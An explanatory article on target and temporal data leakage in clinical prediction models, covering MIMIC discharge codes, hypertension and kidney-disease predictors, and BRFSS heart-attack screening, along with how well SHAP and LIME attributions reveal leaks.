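In an August 2025 preprint of the study, Ramadan and colleagues gave the same explanation for a different surprising code in the random forest, external hemorrhoids. The preprint's models also used age and sex, but their AUROCs were the same as in the later version to two decimal places. The explanation is less convincing for either the hemorrhoids code or the eye code because it would fit almost any minor diagnosis. It may still be true of minor diagnoses in general, and the researchers could test that by comparing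 death rates among patients with similar severe conditions, with and without a minor code.

### What made the researchers suspicious

Ramadan and colleagues learned of the leak from documentation of how the codes arise, not from any of these rankings. They built the models to demonstrate its consequences, and using codes as the only inputs makes sense only for someone who already suspects them. They call the problem "temporal label leakage", following the framework by Davis and colleagues. The importance scores gave readers examples, such as brain death, that need no statistical training to understand.

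The scores did point to the minor codes, which the researchers had apparently not expected. This was the least certain of their findings, and they could have rejected the models without it. Once a developer knows that coders finalize the whole table after discharge, every code in it needs a separate justification, whatever its rank.

In the preprint, Ramadan and colleagues recommended examining the input features and analyzing what models rely on for their outputs. The journal article keeps only the first recommendation. It advises developers to fix the prediction time in advance, trace where each variable comes from and ask clinicians whether they would know its value by then, all of which can be done before training a model. It also recommends that authors publish a short statement of when each type of variable becomes available. The article doesn't explain the change, but the new advice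 fits the way the researchers found the problem.

### The 37 studies that used the codes

To find out how common the practice is, Ramadan and colleagues searched Google Scholar in November 2024 for prediction models based on MIMIC-III or MIMIC-IV. They sorted the results by citations per year and took the first 50 studies that built such a model from each version of the database. Of these 100 studies, 92 predicted an outcome during the same admission, and 37 of those (40%) used ICD codes as inputs. About half of the 37 have titles that mention death or survival. Others are about kidney injury, delirium or length of stay.

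The sample favors prominent papers, so the 40% may not hold for less cited work. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Two of the 37, a preprint and a journal article on kidney injury in patients with acute pancreatitis, have the same first three authors and may describe the same work. If they were counted once, the figure would still be 40%.

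Ramadan and colleagues state that both versions of the database carry explicit warnings against using the codes in this way, which overstates what the documentation contains. The page for MIMIC-III lists as an important consideration that MIMIC's codes are "generated for billing purposes at the end of the hospital stay". MIMIC's *The d_icd_diagnoses table* makes the same point for the later version. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes the codes only as billing data that come from patient discharges. None of these passages forbids using the codes for prediction. Developers have to work out for themselves that a code from the end of the stay is no use to a model that runs at the beginning. In 37 papers, they either did not work this out or decided that their codes were safe.

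Some of them may have been right. Ramadan and colleagues accept the assumption that doctors know about long-standing conditions such as diabetes. If a study used the codes only to record whether patients had diabetes, a hospital could get nearly the same information from the patient's history, and the model might lose very little accuracy in use. A model that used every code from the stay would probably lose much more. The article counts both kinds of study as having used codes.

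Even codes for chronic illness carry some risk of leakage. If doctors first diagnose a patient's diabetes on the third day of the stay, the finished record looks the same as that of a patient diagnosed years earlier. Coders might also be less likely to record diabetes in a patient who died after several complications, which would make the disease look protective. Neither problem is likely to inflate an AUROC as much as a code for cardiac arrest would.

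We can't tell from the count how much the leak inflated any one study's results, because Ramadan and colleagues did not retrain the 37 models without the codes. Anyone with access to MIMIC and a study's original program could easily do this for that study. If the AUROC barely changed, the codes would have done little harm. If it fell sharply, someone would still have to check whether the removed codes described conditions known on arrival.

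The count also doesn't measure how often a published chart showed a leak that its authors missed. The review reports whether each study used codes, but not which codes, whether the authors plotted feature importance, or how they interpreted the plots. Four of the 37 titles contain "interpretable", "explainable" or "transparent". One is Hu, Tan and colleagues' *Application of interpretable machine learning for early prediction of prognosis in acute kidney injury*, from 2022. The others concern death from a clotting disorder in sepsis, death from pneumonia, and heart failure.

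Among the 55 studies that did not use codes, five (9%) have one of these words in the title, compared with 11% of the studies that did. The comparison is crude, because many papers include importance charts without mentioning them in the title, but it gives no evidence that researchers who advertised an interpretable method were more likely to leave the codes out. Hu and colleagues' title also contains the phrase "early prediction", as does the title of the sepsis study. A model that needs a code from the end of the stay can't provide an early prediction, unless the code stands for something the hospital already knew.

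Ramadan and colleagues suspect that the problem is at least as common in studies of private hospital data, where outsiders can't check the documentation. In the preprint, they called it "very unlikely" that the problem was limited to MIMIC, but in the journal version they acknowledge that the study has no findings to support the suspicion. Private data could be safer in one respect, since a team inside a hospital can ask its coders at what point they enter a diagnosis and may have records of when each diagnosis was stored, which MIMIC lacks.

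## Hypertension and kidney-disease models whose published predictor lists showed the leak

Researchers modeling at least two common chronic diseases have published lists of important features that showed a leak, without recognizing it. In 2018, a team predicting new cases of hypertension published a ranking with blood pressure drugs at the top. Many models said to predict chronic kidney disease rely on the same tests that doctors use to diagnose it, and some of their developers have presented those tests' high ranks as a sign that the models make medical sense.

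### Predicting hypertension in Maine

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of Incident Hypertension Within the Next Year*, used health records covering almost 95% of Maine's population to predict which patients with no recorded hypertension would be diagnosed with it in the next calendar year. They trained the model on the 2013 records of 823,627 patients, 92,512 of whom (11.2%) received a first diagnosis in 2014. They tested it on the 2014 records of 680,810 patients, 60,065 of whom (8.8%) received one in 2015.

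The team started with 15,280 features. A statistical filter reduced these to 798, and XGBoost used 169 of them. Prescription drugs made up 98 of the 169. The rest were 30 diagnoses, 19 measures of health care use, 14 social and economic measures, six laboratory tests, age and sex.

The model had an AUROC of 0.917 on the training data and 0.870 on the test data, while earlier hypertension models had scored between 0.71 and 0.81. Of the 41,329 test patients it placed in the highest risk group, 51% received a diagnosis within the year, compared with 1.2% of the 381,544 in the lowest. Age accounted for much of this performance. Almost 60% of the test patients were under 35, and they made up 89% of the lowest risk group. Among patients aged 65 and over, the AUROC was only 0.744.

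Ye and colleagues attributed the model's advantage over earlier ones to "previously ignored but potentially powerful predictors" in the health records. They discussed diabetes, heart disease, education, and how close people lived to parks and food shops, and wrote at length about 18 drugs for mental illness. They mentioned cardiovascular drugs only as a group, and put the ranking of the 80 most important features in an appendix.

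### Blood pressure drugs at the top of the ranking

Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021) pointed out in a letter to the same journal, *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, that five of the six most important features in that appendix were lisinopril, hydrochlorothiazide, enalapril, amlodipine and losartan, all popular drugs for high blood pressure.

The letter argues that the model may have been detecting people who already had hypertension but no diagnosis on record. Suppose a patient was taking lisinopril for high blood pressure in 2013, but nobody entered the diagnosis until 2014. The dataset would count this patient as a new case in 2014, and the model would get credit for predicting it, even though a doctor could have inferred the hypertension from the prescription alone.

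Ye and colleagues came close to noticing this. They listed as a limitation that some patients with hypertension might have no recorded diagnosis, but concluded only that the study might underestimate how common the disease is. Elsewhere in the paper, they treated an antidepressant prescription as a sign of depression because mental health diagnoses had been removed from Maine's data for privacy. By the same reasoning, a lisinopril prescription is a sign of hypertension.

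Finding these drugs among the predictors doesn't prove leakage, because doctors also prescribe some of them for other conditions, such as lisinopril for heart failure and amlodipine for angina. A quarter of the patients in the highest-risk group had a recorded cardiovascular disease, so some may have been taking the drugs for that reason. Anyone with access to the data could count how many patients on each drug had another recorded reason to take it.

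The timing of the diagnoses fits the letter's explanation. In the highest risk group, 21% of patients received a diagnosis in the first three months and 51% by the end of the year. At a steady rate among patients still without a diagnosis, the three-month figure would have been about 16%. If some patients already had the disease and received the code at their next visit, diagnoses would surge early. This is weak evidence, though, because a group that mixes patients at very high and moderate risk would show a similar surge.

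### Why removing the drugs may not be enough

A timestamp check would not flag the drugs, because a prescription from 2013 is already in the record at the start of 2014, when the model would run. Whether the prescription leaks depends on the outcome. If the outcome is the entry of a diagnosis code, the prescription is a fair predictor, and the model may be as accurate as measured. But Ye and colleagues wanted to find people in time to prevent hypertension. A patient already being treated had the disease before prediction time, so the prescription is a consequence of the disease and therefore a proxy for the outcome.

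To repair the model, it would be better to remove the patients who already take a drug for high blood pressure than to delete only the drug columns. Suppose that 88 of 1,000 patients without a recorded diagnosis receive one the next year, and that 40 of the 1,000 already take such a drug, 28 of whom are among the 88. If the developers delete only the columns, the data still count those 28 patients as new cases. The model could still identify many of them from their age, heart disease or frequent visits, and would get credit for predicting a disease they already had. Removing all 40 patients leaves 960 patients and 60 new cases, and the AUROC for them would show how well the model finds people who might still avoid the disease.

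Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues asked for a new AUROC with the leak fixed. The journal invited the paper's corresponding author to reply but received no response. Neither the paper nor the letter gives a result without the drugs as predictors, so it is unclear how much the drugs contributed to the AUROC of 0.870.

The letter does report a result for a different task, predicting which COVID-19 patients would go to intensive care. One feature was mechanical ventilation, which usually starts after a patient arrives there. Without this feature, the AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.64, and the share of predicted admissions that were correct fell from 49% to 17%. A single leaked feature can therefore make a large difference, but this result is weak evidence for the size of the effect in Maine.

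*Machine Learning Prediction of Incident Hypertension in Australian Men* is loosely comparable to the study by Ye and colleagues. It followed 13,519 men who were free of hypertension at the start and counted a new case when a man received a drug for high blood pressure. Its outcome was therefore the kind of record that Ye and colleagues used as an input. The AUROC was about 0.77. The gap of 0.10 between the two models is not an estimate of the leak, because the Australian model predicted ten years ahead, included only men and used 25 features.

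Ye and colleagues reported that their model was already in use in Maine. If it assigned patients who were taking lisinopril to the highest risk group, the warning came too late for prevention, although it might have helped clinics find missing diagnoses.

### Kidney tests that define the disease

Inputs and outcome are even more closely linked in models of chronic kidney disease. Suleiman, Garba and colleagues (2026) explain in *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* that the international definition requires an abnormality of kidney structure or function that lasts at least three months and affects health. Doctors usually look for such an abnormality with two measurements.

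Doctors use two measurements to diagnose chronic kidney disease. One is the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which indicates how much blood the kidneys filter each minute. Laboratories usually calculate it from the patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, which rises when the kidneys fail. An eGFR below 60 for three months is enough for a diagnosis. The other is the urine level of albumin, a protein that healthy kidneys mostly keep in the blood.

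With the widely used 2021 CKD-EPI formula, a 60-year-old man has an eGFR of about 63 if his creatinine is 1.3 mg/dL and about 58 if it is 1.4. A model given his age, sex and creatinine can therefore learn which side of the cut-off he is on. If it predicts whether he has kidney disease now, it is mostly repeating the laboratory's eGFR calculation.

The same tests are legitimate inputs when a model predicts a future outcome. The Kidney Failure Risk Equation, for example, uses age, sex, eGFR and urine albumin to estimate whether a patient with kidney disease will later develop kidney failure. But of the 169 studies Suleiman and colleagues reviewed, 122 (72%) detected or classified existing disease, including all 70 that used public benchmark datasets. Only 46 clearly predicted a later outcome.

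### A leakage score for 19 studies

In July 2026, Hossain, Kibria and Shahriar (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction*, scored 19 studies for three kinds of leakage:

| Category | What counts | Examples | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Part of the diagnostic criteria | eGFR, creatinine, urine albumin | 2 |
| Proxy | Closely tied to one of those tests | Blood urea nitrogen, cystatin C | 0 to 2 |
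| Temporal | Recorded after the outcome | Dialysis, drugs started after diagnosis | 2 |

A feature earned one proxy point if its absolute correlation with a diagnostic test was at least 0.6, and two if it was at least 0.85. The reviewers could also award proxy points on medical grounds when the correlation was lower. They classed a total of three or more points as high leakage.

Twelve studies scored 4, two scored 3, one scored 2 and four scored 0. None received points for temporal leakage, but the studies gave too little information about dates for the reviewers to check this properly.

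Mean reported accuracy was 95.5% in the 14 high-leakage studies and 80.2% in the other five, a difference of 15.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.2 to 24.4). Hossain and colleagues conclude that leakage inflated the reported accuracy.

Leakage probably raised the reported accuracy, but comparing the high-leakage and low-leakage studies is a poor way to measure how much. Eight of the 14 high-leakage studies used the same public dataset of 400 patients from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, and none of the five low-leakage studies did. The eight results are not independent, so the gap in accuracy could partly reflect how easy that dataset is. Accuracy also depends on how common the disease is, which varied widely between datasets.

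The scoring rates a study that uses creatinine but no proxies as low leakage, with a score of 2, even though the model has the test that largely defines the disease. The proxy points therefore decide which group such a study falls into. In the UCI data, the correlations with the diagnostic tests were only about 0.5 to 0.6, which would earn at most one point. The reviewers gave these studies two points because several related measurements, such as blood urea and hemoglobin, together reveal poor kidney function. That makes medical sense, but the resulting score of 4 depends on the reviewers' judgement rather than the correlations.

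The low-leakage group also contains leakage, although the abstract calls it leakage-free. One of its five studies used the urine albumin-to-creatinine ratio, a standard diagnostic measure. The reviewers' table of predictors lists a measure of urine albumin for three of the five. For one of these three, the score of 0 applies to a version of the model without laboratory tests.

A more basic objection is that the direct category ignores when the test took place. Hossain and colleagues' notes say that one study that scored 4 used "baseline features prior to outcome" and that one that scored 3 used features from before the index date. The notes also describe the inputs of two more high-scoring studies as baseline data. If those models predicted disease that developed later, a creatinine test at the start was a fair input, and some of the 14 may not have leaked under the definition based on prediction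 time.

### Adding the leaked features one group at a time

Hossain and colleagues also trained four types of model with and without the suspect features. This is a better test of the effect because it does not compare different groups of patients. The table gives the accuracy of each model, with its AUROC in brackets:

| Model | No leaked features | With proxies | With diagnostic tests |
|---|---|---|---|
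| CatBoost | 96.25% (0.986) | 97.50% (1.000) | 100% (1.000) |
| Stacked ensemble | 96.25% (0.987) | 97.50% (1.000) | 100% (1.000) |
| LightGBM | 97.50% (0.994) | 97.50% (0.999) | 98.75% (1.000) |
| AdaBoost | 92.50% (0.985) | 97.50% (1.000) | 100% (1.000) |

Accuracy rose by 1.25 to 7.5 percentage points from the first column to the last, much less than the 15.3-point gap between the two groups of studies. All the accuracies are multiples of 1.25%, which suggests a test set of 80 patients, or a fifth of the UCI dataset. If so, the diagnostic tests corrected CatBoost's last three errors but only one of LightGBM's two.

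The gains from the leaked features could not have been much larger, because the models were already close to perfect without them, with every AUROC at 0.985 or above. These high scores are the more surprising result, because if leakage were the main reason for them on this dataset, removing it should have lowered them to something like the 80% of the low-leakage studies.

One possible explanation is that the remaining columns still describe the consequences of kidney disease, since they include appetite, swollen feet and other signs that can accompany advanced illness. Another possible explanation is that the patients were either clearly ill or clearly healthy, so almost any set of measurements would separate them. In either case, the UCI data do not test early prediction, even with the diagnostic tests removed.

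### How researchers read the rankings

Hossain and colleagues did not count how many of the 19 studies ranked a diagnostic test first. They list creatinine as the top predictor in one study, eGFR and creatinine as the top predictors in another, and creatinine as the primary feature in a third. For most of the others, they record only that the model used a diagnostic test. Creatinine was a predictor in 13 studies, a measure of urine albumin in 12 and eGFR in five, but these counts do not show how heavily the models relied on each test.

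They also did not count how many of the studies used SHAP. When selecting papers, they considered whether a study used some method of interpretation, so the sample should favor studies that did. Six of the 19 titles contain the word "explainable". Four of these six studies scored 4, as did eight of the other 13. In this small sample, there is no sign that researchers who put "explainable" in the title were more likely to leave out the diagnostic tests.

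SHAP was less common in Suleiman and colleagues' larger sample, where only 16 of the 169 studies reported any explicit method of explanation and seven of those used SHAP. None properly tested whether clinicians found the explanations accurate or useful. Suleiman and colleagues point out that the important features were often already known to be associated with kidney disease, and that a model may simply be "rediscovering" the definition of the disease.

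Some researchers have presented such rankings as a strength. Chouit, Rachdi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable machine learning for chronic kidney disease prediction*, trained models on the UCI data and on records of 491 patients from Tawam Hospital in the United Arab Emirates. They report that SHAP identified "clinically relevant predictors", and they name baseline eGFR first for the hospital patients.

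That description would be accurate whether or not eGFR leaked. *Investigation on explainable machine learning models to predict chronic kidney diseases* (Ghosh and Khandoker, 2024) also used records of 491 patients, apparently the same ones, and Hossain and colleagues describe it as using baseline features from before the outcome. In those records, an early eGFR may well be a legitimate predictor of later disease, whereas in the UCI data the tests and the diagnosis come from about the same time. But a SHAP chart with a kidney test at the top could look identical for both datasets.

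A predictor's high rank also doesn't mean that the model does well. In Ghosh and Khandoker's data, 435 of the 491 patients did not have kidney disease, so a program that always answered "no" would be right 88.6% of the time. Chouit and colleagues' model for the hospital patients had an accuracy of 88.4%. If the same proportion of their test patients did not have kidney disease, the model was no more accurate than that program, although its AUROC of 0.904 shows that it ranked patients much better than chance.

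In *Explainable AI for Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction in Medical IoT*, Rezk, Alshathri and colleagues (2025) discuss an earlier study that used SHAP and write that explainable machine learning can help doctors find the underlying causes of kidney disease. But SHAP only measures how an input affects a model's output. High creatinine would get a large SHAP value in such a model, even though it results from failing kidneys rather than causing them to fail. The paper by Rezk, Alshathri and colleagues is one of the studies that Hossain and colleagues gave a score of 4.

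Researchers sometimes use the feature ranking to choose a model's inputs, which can concentrate a leak. *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications*, a survey, describes a study that used SHAP to select 13 of the 24 features in the UCI data. A model trained on these 13 did about as well as one trained on all 24. The survey cites this as evidence that a few inexpensive, clinically relevant tests could be enough for early diagnosis. But if the tests that define the disease rank highest, this procedure keeps them and discards weaker features that might have given real warning. The smaller model would then be expected to perform well because of the leak.

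Checking only whether creatinine tops the chart is also unreliable. In *Enhancing machine learning-based forecasting of chronic renal disease with explainable AI*, the SHAP chart highlights hemoglobin, albumin and blood urea. Hemoglobin often falls in kidney disease because damaged kidneys produce less of the hormone that stimulates red blood cell production, so a model can use it as a partial substitute for a kidney test. A reader without medical training might mistake it for an independent risk factor.

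A glass-box model could give a better clue to leakage than a ranking of predictors. If the developers had created the label by applying a cut-off of 60 to eGFR, the shape function for eGFR would be nearly flat on either side of 60 and change sharply there. Risk of future disease should usually change more gradually. A bar chart of average SHAP values would not show this jump at all. The clue would be weaker if the model had creatinine instead of eGFR, because the matching cut-off for creatinine varies with age and sex.

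### The case for publishing the list

Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues would have had little evidence of the leak without a feature ranking, although these examples could also be taken as an argument against such rankings. The main text of the hypertension paper groups the drugs by disease and reports a high but not implausible AUROC, while the appendix names the drugs. Readers who knew them could recognize the leak from the top six lines. Their letter reached the journal in May 2018, about three months after the paper appeared, but the journal did not publish it until February 2021.

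Although the blood pressure drugs were only a few of the model's 169 features, they ranked at the top, so they probably had more than a negligible effect on the predictions.

The predictor ranking added less for kidney disease. Hossain and colleagues scored the studies mainly by checking whether creatinine, eGFR or urine albumin was among the inputs, which requires only a table of variables. Researchers can make the same check before training a model, as the team studying smoking dependence did.

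Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues did not credit the ranking with detecting the leak. They wrote that no statistical method can do so, and that researchers need to work out how each predictor relates to the outcome over time. Their own case fits this, since readers could recognize the leak from the drug names only if they knew what the drugs were for. Ye and colleagues had the same list, and several of them worked in medical departments, so they probably knew what the drugs were for. They seem to have read the list for risk factors without asking whether patients taking the drugs already had the disease.

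*Machine learning for risk stratification of hypertensive disorders of pregnancy*, a study in Tanzania, acknowledges that blood pressure is both a predictor and part of the outcome. It states that the high AUROC therefore does not represent prediction of future disease, and presents the model as a screening tool for clinics where visits are few and measurements unreliable. To limit the leak, the researchers added other features, tested the model on an independent dataset and examined cases where it disagreed with the usual blood pressure thresholds. Adding features leaves the overlap in place because the model still has the blood pressure readings, and using those readings would still improve its score on an independent dataset labelled by the same thresholds. Examining the disagreements is more useful, because those are the only cases where a clinician could learn something new from the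 model.

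## Heart-attack screening models that were given later diagnoses

The published kidney-disease studies differed in their patients as well as their inputs, so comparing them was a poor way to measure the effect of a leak. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training ten types of model on the same survey answers, with and without two suspect features. The models predict whether a person has ever had a heart attack. All ten had an AUROC of about 0.89 with both features and about 0.84 without them. The team describes 0.89 as the usual result in dozens of earlier studies.

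The team chose the two features before fitting any model, so they identified the leak from their knowledge of the data. In their preprint, they also test how closely SHAP and LIME, another attribution method, reproduce the feature importances of a model that can be read directly.

### Two questions without dates

The data come from the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System, a yearly telephone survey of American adults. In the 2022 questionnaire (CDC, 2023), interviewers ask whether a health professional has ever told the respondent that they had a heart attack. A "yes" is the outcome the models predict. Interviewers next ask the same question about angina or coronary heart disease. Coronary heart disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the heart, causes most heart attacks and can produce the chest pain called angina.

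Interviewers don't ask for the date of either diagnosis. Some people have angina for years before a heart attack, while others learn that their arteries are narrowed only when they are treated for a heart attack. Both groups answer yes to both questions, but for the second group the diagnosis is a consequence of the heart attack. The two questions overlap so much that CDC also combines them into a single variable for people who report either condition, listed in its *Summary Matrix of Calculated Variables (CV) in the 2022 Data File*.

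The other suspect feature is whether the respondent has ever had a CT scan of the chest. The question is in the survey's section on lung cancer screening, but in North Carolina only 22.7% of respondents who had had a chest scan said that any of their scans was mainly to check for lung cancer (NCDHHS, *2022 BRFSS Survey Results*). Hospitals may scan patients who arrive with chest pain, so the scan can be a record of the heart attack itself.

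In a second table from NCDHHS, 80.1% of people with a history of heart attack, coronary heart disease or stroke had had a scan, compared with 34.0% of everyone else. In that state, the scan alone would have an AUROC of about 0.73 for this broader group of diseases. But scans were also common among people with diabetes (66.9%) and current smokers (54.4%), who are at higher risk of a heart attack. The scan would therefore predict heart attacks to some extent even if every scan had been done before the heart attack.

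This makes the case against the scan weaker than the case against angina. Bin Tareaf and colleagues always removed the two together, so their results don't show how much each contributed.

### The same loss in all ten models

Of the 442,067 respondents, 25,108 (5.7%) reported a heart attack. The researchers trained two versions of logistic regression, a random forest, three kinds of boosted trees, an EBM, a neural net and two tabular foundation models. A tabular foundation model predicts the outcome for new rows from a table of known cases, without training on that task. The researchers split the data at random five times, and each time tested the models on a fifth of the respondents.

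They sorted 39 features into five sets:

| Feature set | Features | AUROC of the EBM | Range across all ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 39 | 0.8927 | 0.8905 to 0.8933 |
| Without angina and chest scan | 37 | 0.8430 | 0.8395 to 0.8440 |
| Also without past stroke | 36 | 0.8354 | 0.8309 to 0.8362 |
| The 37, limited to core questions in both 2022 and 2023 | 34 | 0.8411 | 0.8385 to 0.8423 |
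| No diagnoses, tests or other medical care | 15 | 0.8225 | 0.8178 to 0.8225 |

Removing angina and the chest scan lowered every model's AUROC by 0.049 to 0.051. Removing another 22 features, which left the set of 15, lowered it by only about 0.02 more.

The loss looks larger when measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which takes account of how rare heart attacks are. This area is roughly the share of people flagged by a model who had a heart attack, averaged over strict and loose thresholds. Random guessing would score 0.057 here. Removing the two features lowered the EBM's score from 0.421 to 0.263.

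Every model lost nearly the same amount of performance without the two features, so the extra performance came from the features rather than from how the models combined them. Logistic regression scored 0.8911 with the two features, while the best model without them scored 0.8440. Someone comparing two papers could easily mistake such a difference in inputs for a better algorithm.

But the similar drop in all ten scores doesn't show that the two features leaked. Removing age, a legitimate predictor of heart attacks, would probably also lower all ten by similar amounts, because every type of model can use it. The argument that angina and the scan are leaks depends on what the questions mean and when the diagnosis or scan could have taken place.

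Removing the features slightly widened the band the models fell in, from 0.0028 to 0.0045, although Bin Tareaf and colleagues write that it "collapsed" the models into the second band. In the water-quality data and the hospital pneumonia contest, a gap between simple and flexible models had been a clue to the leak. There was no such gap here because logistic regression can use a yes-or-no answer that strongly predicts the outcome as easily as any other model can.

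### How the researchers identified the two features

Bin Tareaf and colleagues state that they fixed the feature sets before fitting any model. Their supplement, however, describes settings frozen before "full-scale execution", so they might have done small trial runs earlier. They did not enter the settings in a public registry. Still, they cite earlier work on leakage, including the framework by Davis and colleagues and the study of discharge codes by Ramadan and colleagues, so they already had a reason to look for diagnoses that could follow the outcome.

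The EBM didn't help identify the leak. It learned from the leaked answers as readily as the other models did, and its performance fell as much when they were removed. The preprint doesn't show the EBM's terms for angina or the chest scan. The angina term was presumably a large step upwards, which any cardiologist would expect. The scan term might have been more useful. A scan doesn't cause heart attacks, so seeing the term could have prompted a reader to look up the question.

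The leak wasn't evident from the scores either. An AUROC of 0.89 is high but believable, and its agreement with earlier studies would have reassured most developers. Comparing a score with published results can reveal a leak only if the earlier models didn't have the same one.

Testing the models on another year's survey would not necessarily have revealed leakage either. The researchers applied their 2022 models, without refitting, to 430,755 respondents from 2023, and the AUROCs fell by less than 0.002. They tested only the models with the 34-feature set, which excludes both suspect features. A model that used angina would probably have done just as well in another year if interviewers asked the same question.

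### Other places to draw the line

Bin Tareaf and colleagues concede that "other boundaries are defensible". One could argue for keeping angina, because an existing diagnosis is a legitimate and important input for a model that forecasts heart attacks in people who have not had one. But these data don't show whether angina was diagnosed before or after the heart attack.

One could also argue for removing many more features. The researchers acknowledge that the 37-feature set still reflects medical care after a heart attack, for example through how recently a person had a checkup. Past stroke is also debatable, because it signals diseased arteries but may have come before or after the heart attack. Leaving it out lowered each model's score by about 0.008.

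Even the smallest set has the same problem, because it includes general health, exercise and smoking, all of which a heart attack can change. Someone who gave up smoking in hospital would appear in the data as a former smoker who had a heart attack. The AUROC of 0.82 is therefore not leak-free. Strictly requiring every input to predate the outcome would leave little more than sex, race and perhaps height.

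The choice of outcome causes this difficulty. Everyone counted as a case has survived a heart attack and knows about it, so a clinic could find them by asking. The researchers accept that the survey can't include fatal or undiagnosed heart attacks, and they describe the task as screening rather than forecasting. To test whether a model gives useful warning, they would need to follow people who have not had a heart attack and count those who later do, as the Australian study did for hypertension.

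### An accuracy of 99% on the same survey

In 2024, Iacobescu and colleagues reported that a model predicted heart disease from the 2021 survey with 99% accuracy. In *Comment on Iacobescu et al. Evaluating Binary Classifiers for Cardiovascular Disease Prediction*, Eltawil, Byham-Gray and colleagues (2026) considered this implausible. After reading the methods section, they concluded that there was a different kind of leak, in which Iacobescu's team had altered the data before setting the test cases aside.

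Only about 8% of the respondents had heart disease, so the original team had used SMOTE-ENN to balance the two groups. This procedure creates artificial patients by interpolating between similar real ones, then deletes records whose labels differ from their neighbours'. It increased the dataset from 306,939 records to 472,485. If a developer splits the data into training and test sets only after this step, some artificial patients in the training set will closely resemble patients in the test set. The model with 99% accuracy was a nearest-neighbour model that classified each person by the two most similar training records, so these resemblances could easily raise its test accuracy.

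Eltawil and colleagues rebuilt the procedure and then corrected it by splitting the data first. They report these accuracies:

| Model | Published | Rebuilt with the fault | Split first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 99% | 92% | 77% |
| Random forest | 94% | 95% | 84% |
| Gradient boosting | 95% | 95% | 87% |
| Logistic regression | 88% | 85% | 68% |

Duplicates may not explain the whole drop in accuracy. The faulty procedure also changes the test set by adding artificial cases of heart disease and deleting many of the records that are hardest to classify. Accuracy is also hard to interpret here because, on the original mix of respondents, always answering "no" would be right about 92% of the time, more often than any of the corrected models.

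In their *Reply to Eltawil et al. Comment on Iacobescu et al* (2026), Iacobescu and colleagues withdrew the near-perfect results. When they split the data first, the nearest-neighbour model had an AUROC of 0.714. They rejected the suggestion that using only two neighbours was itself a sign of leakage, because the same setting gave ordinary scores under the corrected procedure. That is a fair reply, although a setting that is harmless on clean data can still make contamination worse.

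Bin Tareaf and colleagues say their work generalises this correction to more models and feature sets, but the two faults are different. Eltawil and colleagues found contamination between training and test data, which a SHAP chart would not have revealed, and they used no feature attribution.

### SHAP and LIME against known importances

For most models, nobody knows the true importance of each feature, so it is hard to tell whether an attribution is right. Researchers often remove the features that an attribution ranks highly and measure how much the output changes, but these tests have severe limitations, according to the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025). An EBM provides a better standard because a developer can calculate exactly how much each of its terms contributes on average.

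Bin Tareaf and colleagues used these exact importances to test TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME. TreeSHAP is the fast version of SHAP for tree models. KernelSHAP estimates SHAP values for any model by changing the inputs and recording the outputs. LIME also changes the inputs around one case, but then fits a simple model to the outputs and reports what that model relies on. The simple model may not behave like the original.

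The researchers compared each method's ranking of the features with the exact ranking by Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of feature pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in opposite orders is (1 − τ) / 2.

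| Method | Model it explained | Explanation samples | τ | Pairs in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP | XGBoost | 10,000 | 0.884 | 5.8% |
| KernelSHAP | EBM | 25 | 0.724 | 13.8% |
| KernelSHAP | EBM | 500 | 0.870 | 6.5% |
| LIME | EBM | Any number tested | About 0.63 | About 19% |

XGBoost and the EBM are different models, so the TreeSHAP result is not an error rate. XGBoost may rely on the features in a slightly different order, so both rankings could be correct. That would also explain why the correlation stopped rising no matter how many samples the researchers used.

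The KernelSHAP result is a fairer test because both rankings describe the same model. But if a sample here means one respondent, some of the disagreement at 25 samples probably comes from averaging over so few people. Pair terms may also contribute. An EBM can list a pair's importance separately, while SHAP divides it between the two features, so even exact SHAP values might not reproduce the EBM's ranking. The researchers don't explain how they handled pair terms.

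Earlier comparisons also favour SHAP over LIME. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023) used models whose feature contributions were known in advance. SHAP came closest to the true values on every real dataset, often by several orders of magnitude, but all the methods became less accurate as the number of features and interactions grew. *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff* (2021) compared lists of the most important words in a logistic regression trained on clinical text. The SHAP list differed from the true one by a single word on each side. The LIME list shared only two words with it, one of which was "intubated".

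### What a top-ten list can leave out

LIME would be a poor guide for an auditor who reads only the ten highest features. Its top ten had a Jaccard index of 0.45 with the EBM's true top ten, meaning that 45% of the features on either list were on both. LIME therefore missed about four of the ten, since two lists of ten that share six features have an index of 6/14, or 0.43. This is slightly fewer than Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest when they describe LIME as misidentifying roughly half of the strongest features.

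SHAP did better overall, but a high rank correlation doesn't guarantee that the top of the list is right. If an attribution method ranks the most important of 39 features 11th and keeps the others in the correct order, only ten of the 741 pairs are reversed, so τ is still 0.97, higher than any result in the table. An auditor who checked only the top ten features would miss the most important one.

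A small sample may also contain no examples of a rare leak. If five people in 1,000 have a leaking code, a random sample of 25 has an 88% chance of including none of them. In a sample of 500, the chance falls to 8%. The angina answer is much more common, so a small sample is less likely to leave it out.

The experiment doesn't show whether SHAP or LIME would have ranked angina and the chest scan near the top, because the researchers don't report either feature's rank or which feature set they used for the comparison. If they used their main set, which had 37 features, it contained neither leak. An auditor who saw angina at the top might also be reassured by it, as some researchers were by the kidney tests. With only 39 features, it would be safer to ignore the ranking and look up every question in the questionnaire, where the missing dates are easy to notice.

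## The Epic sepsis alert and signs that treatment had begun

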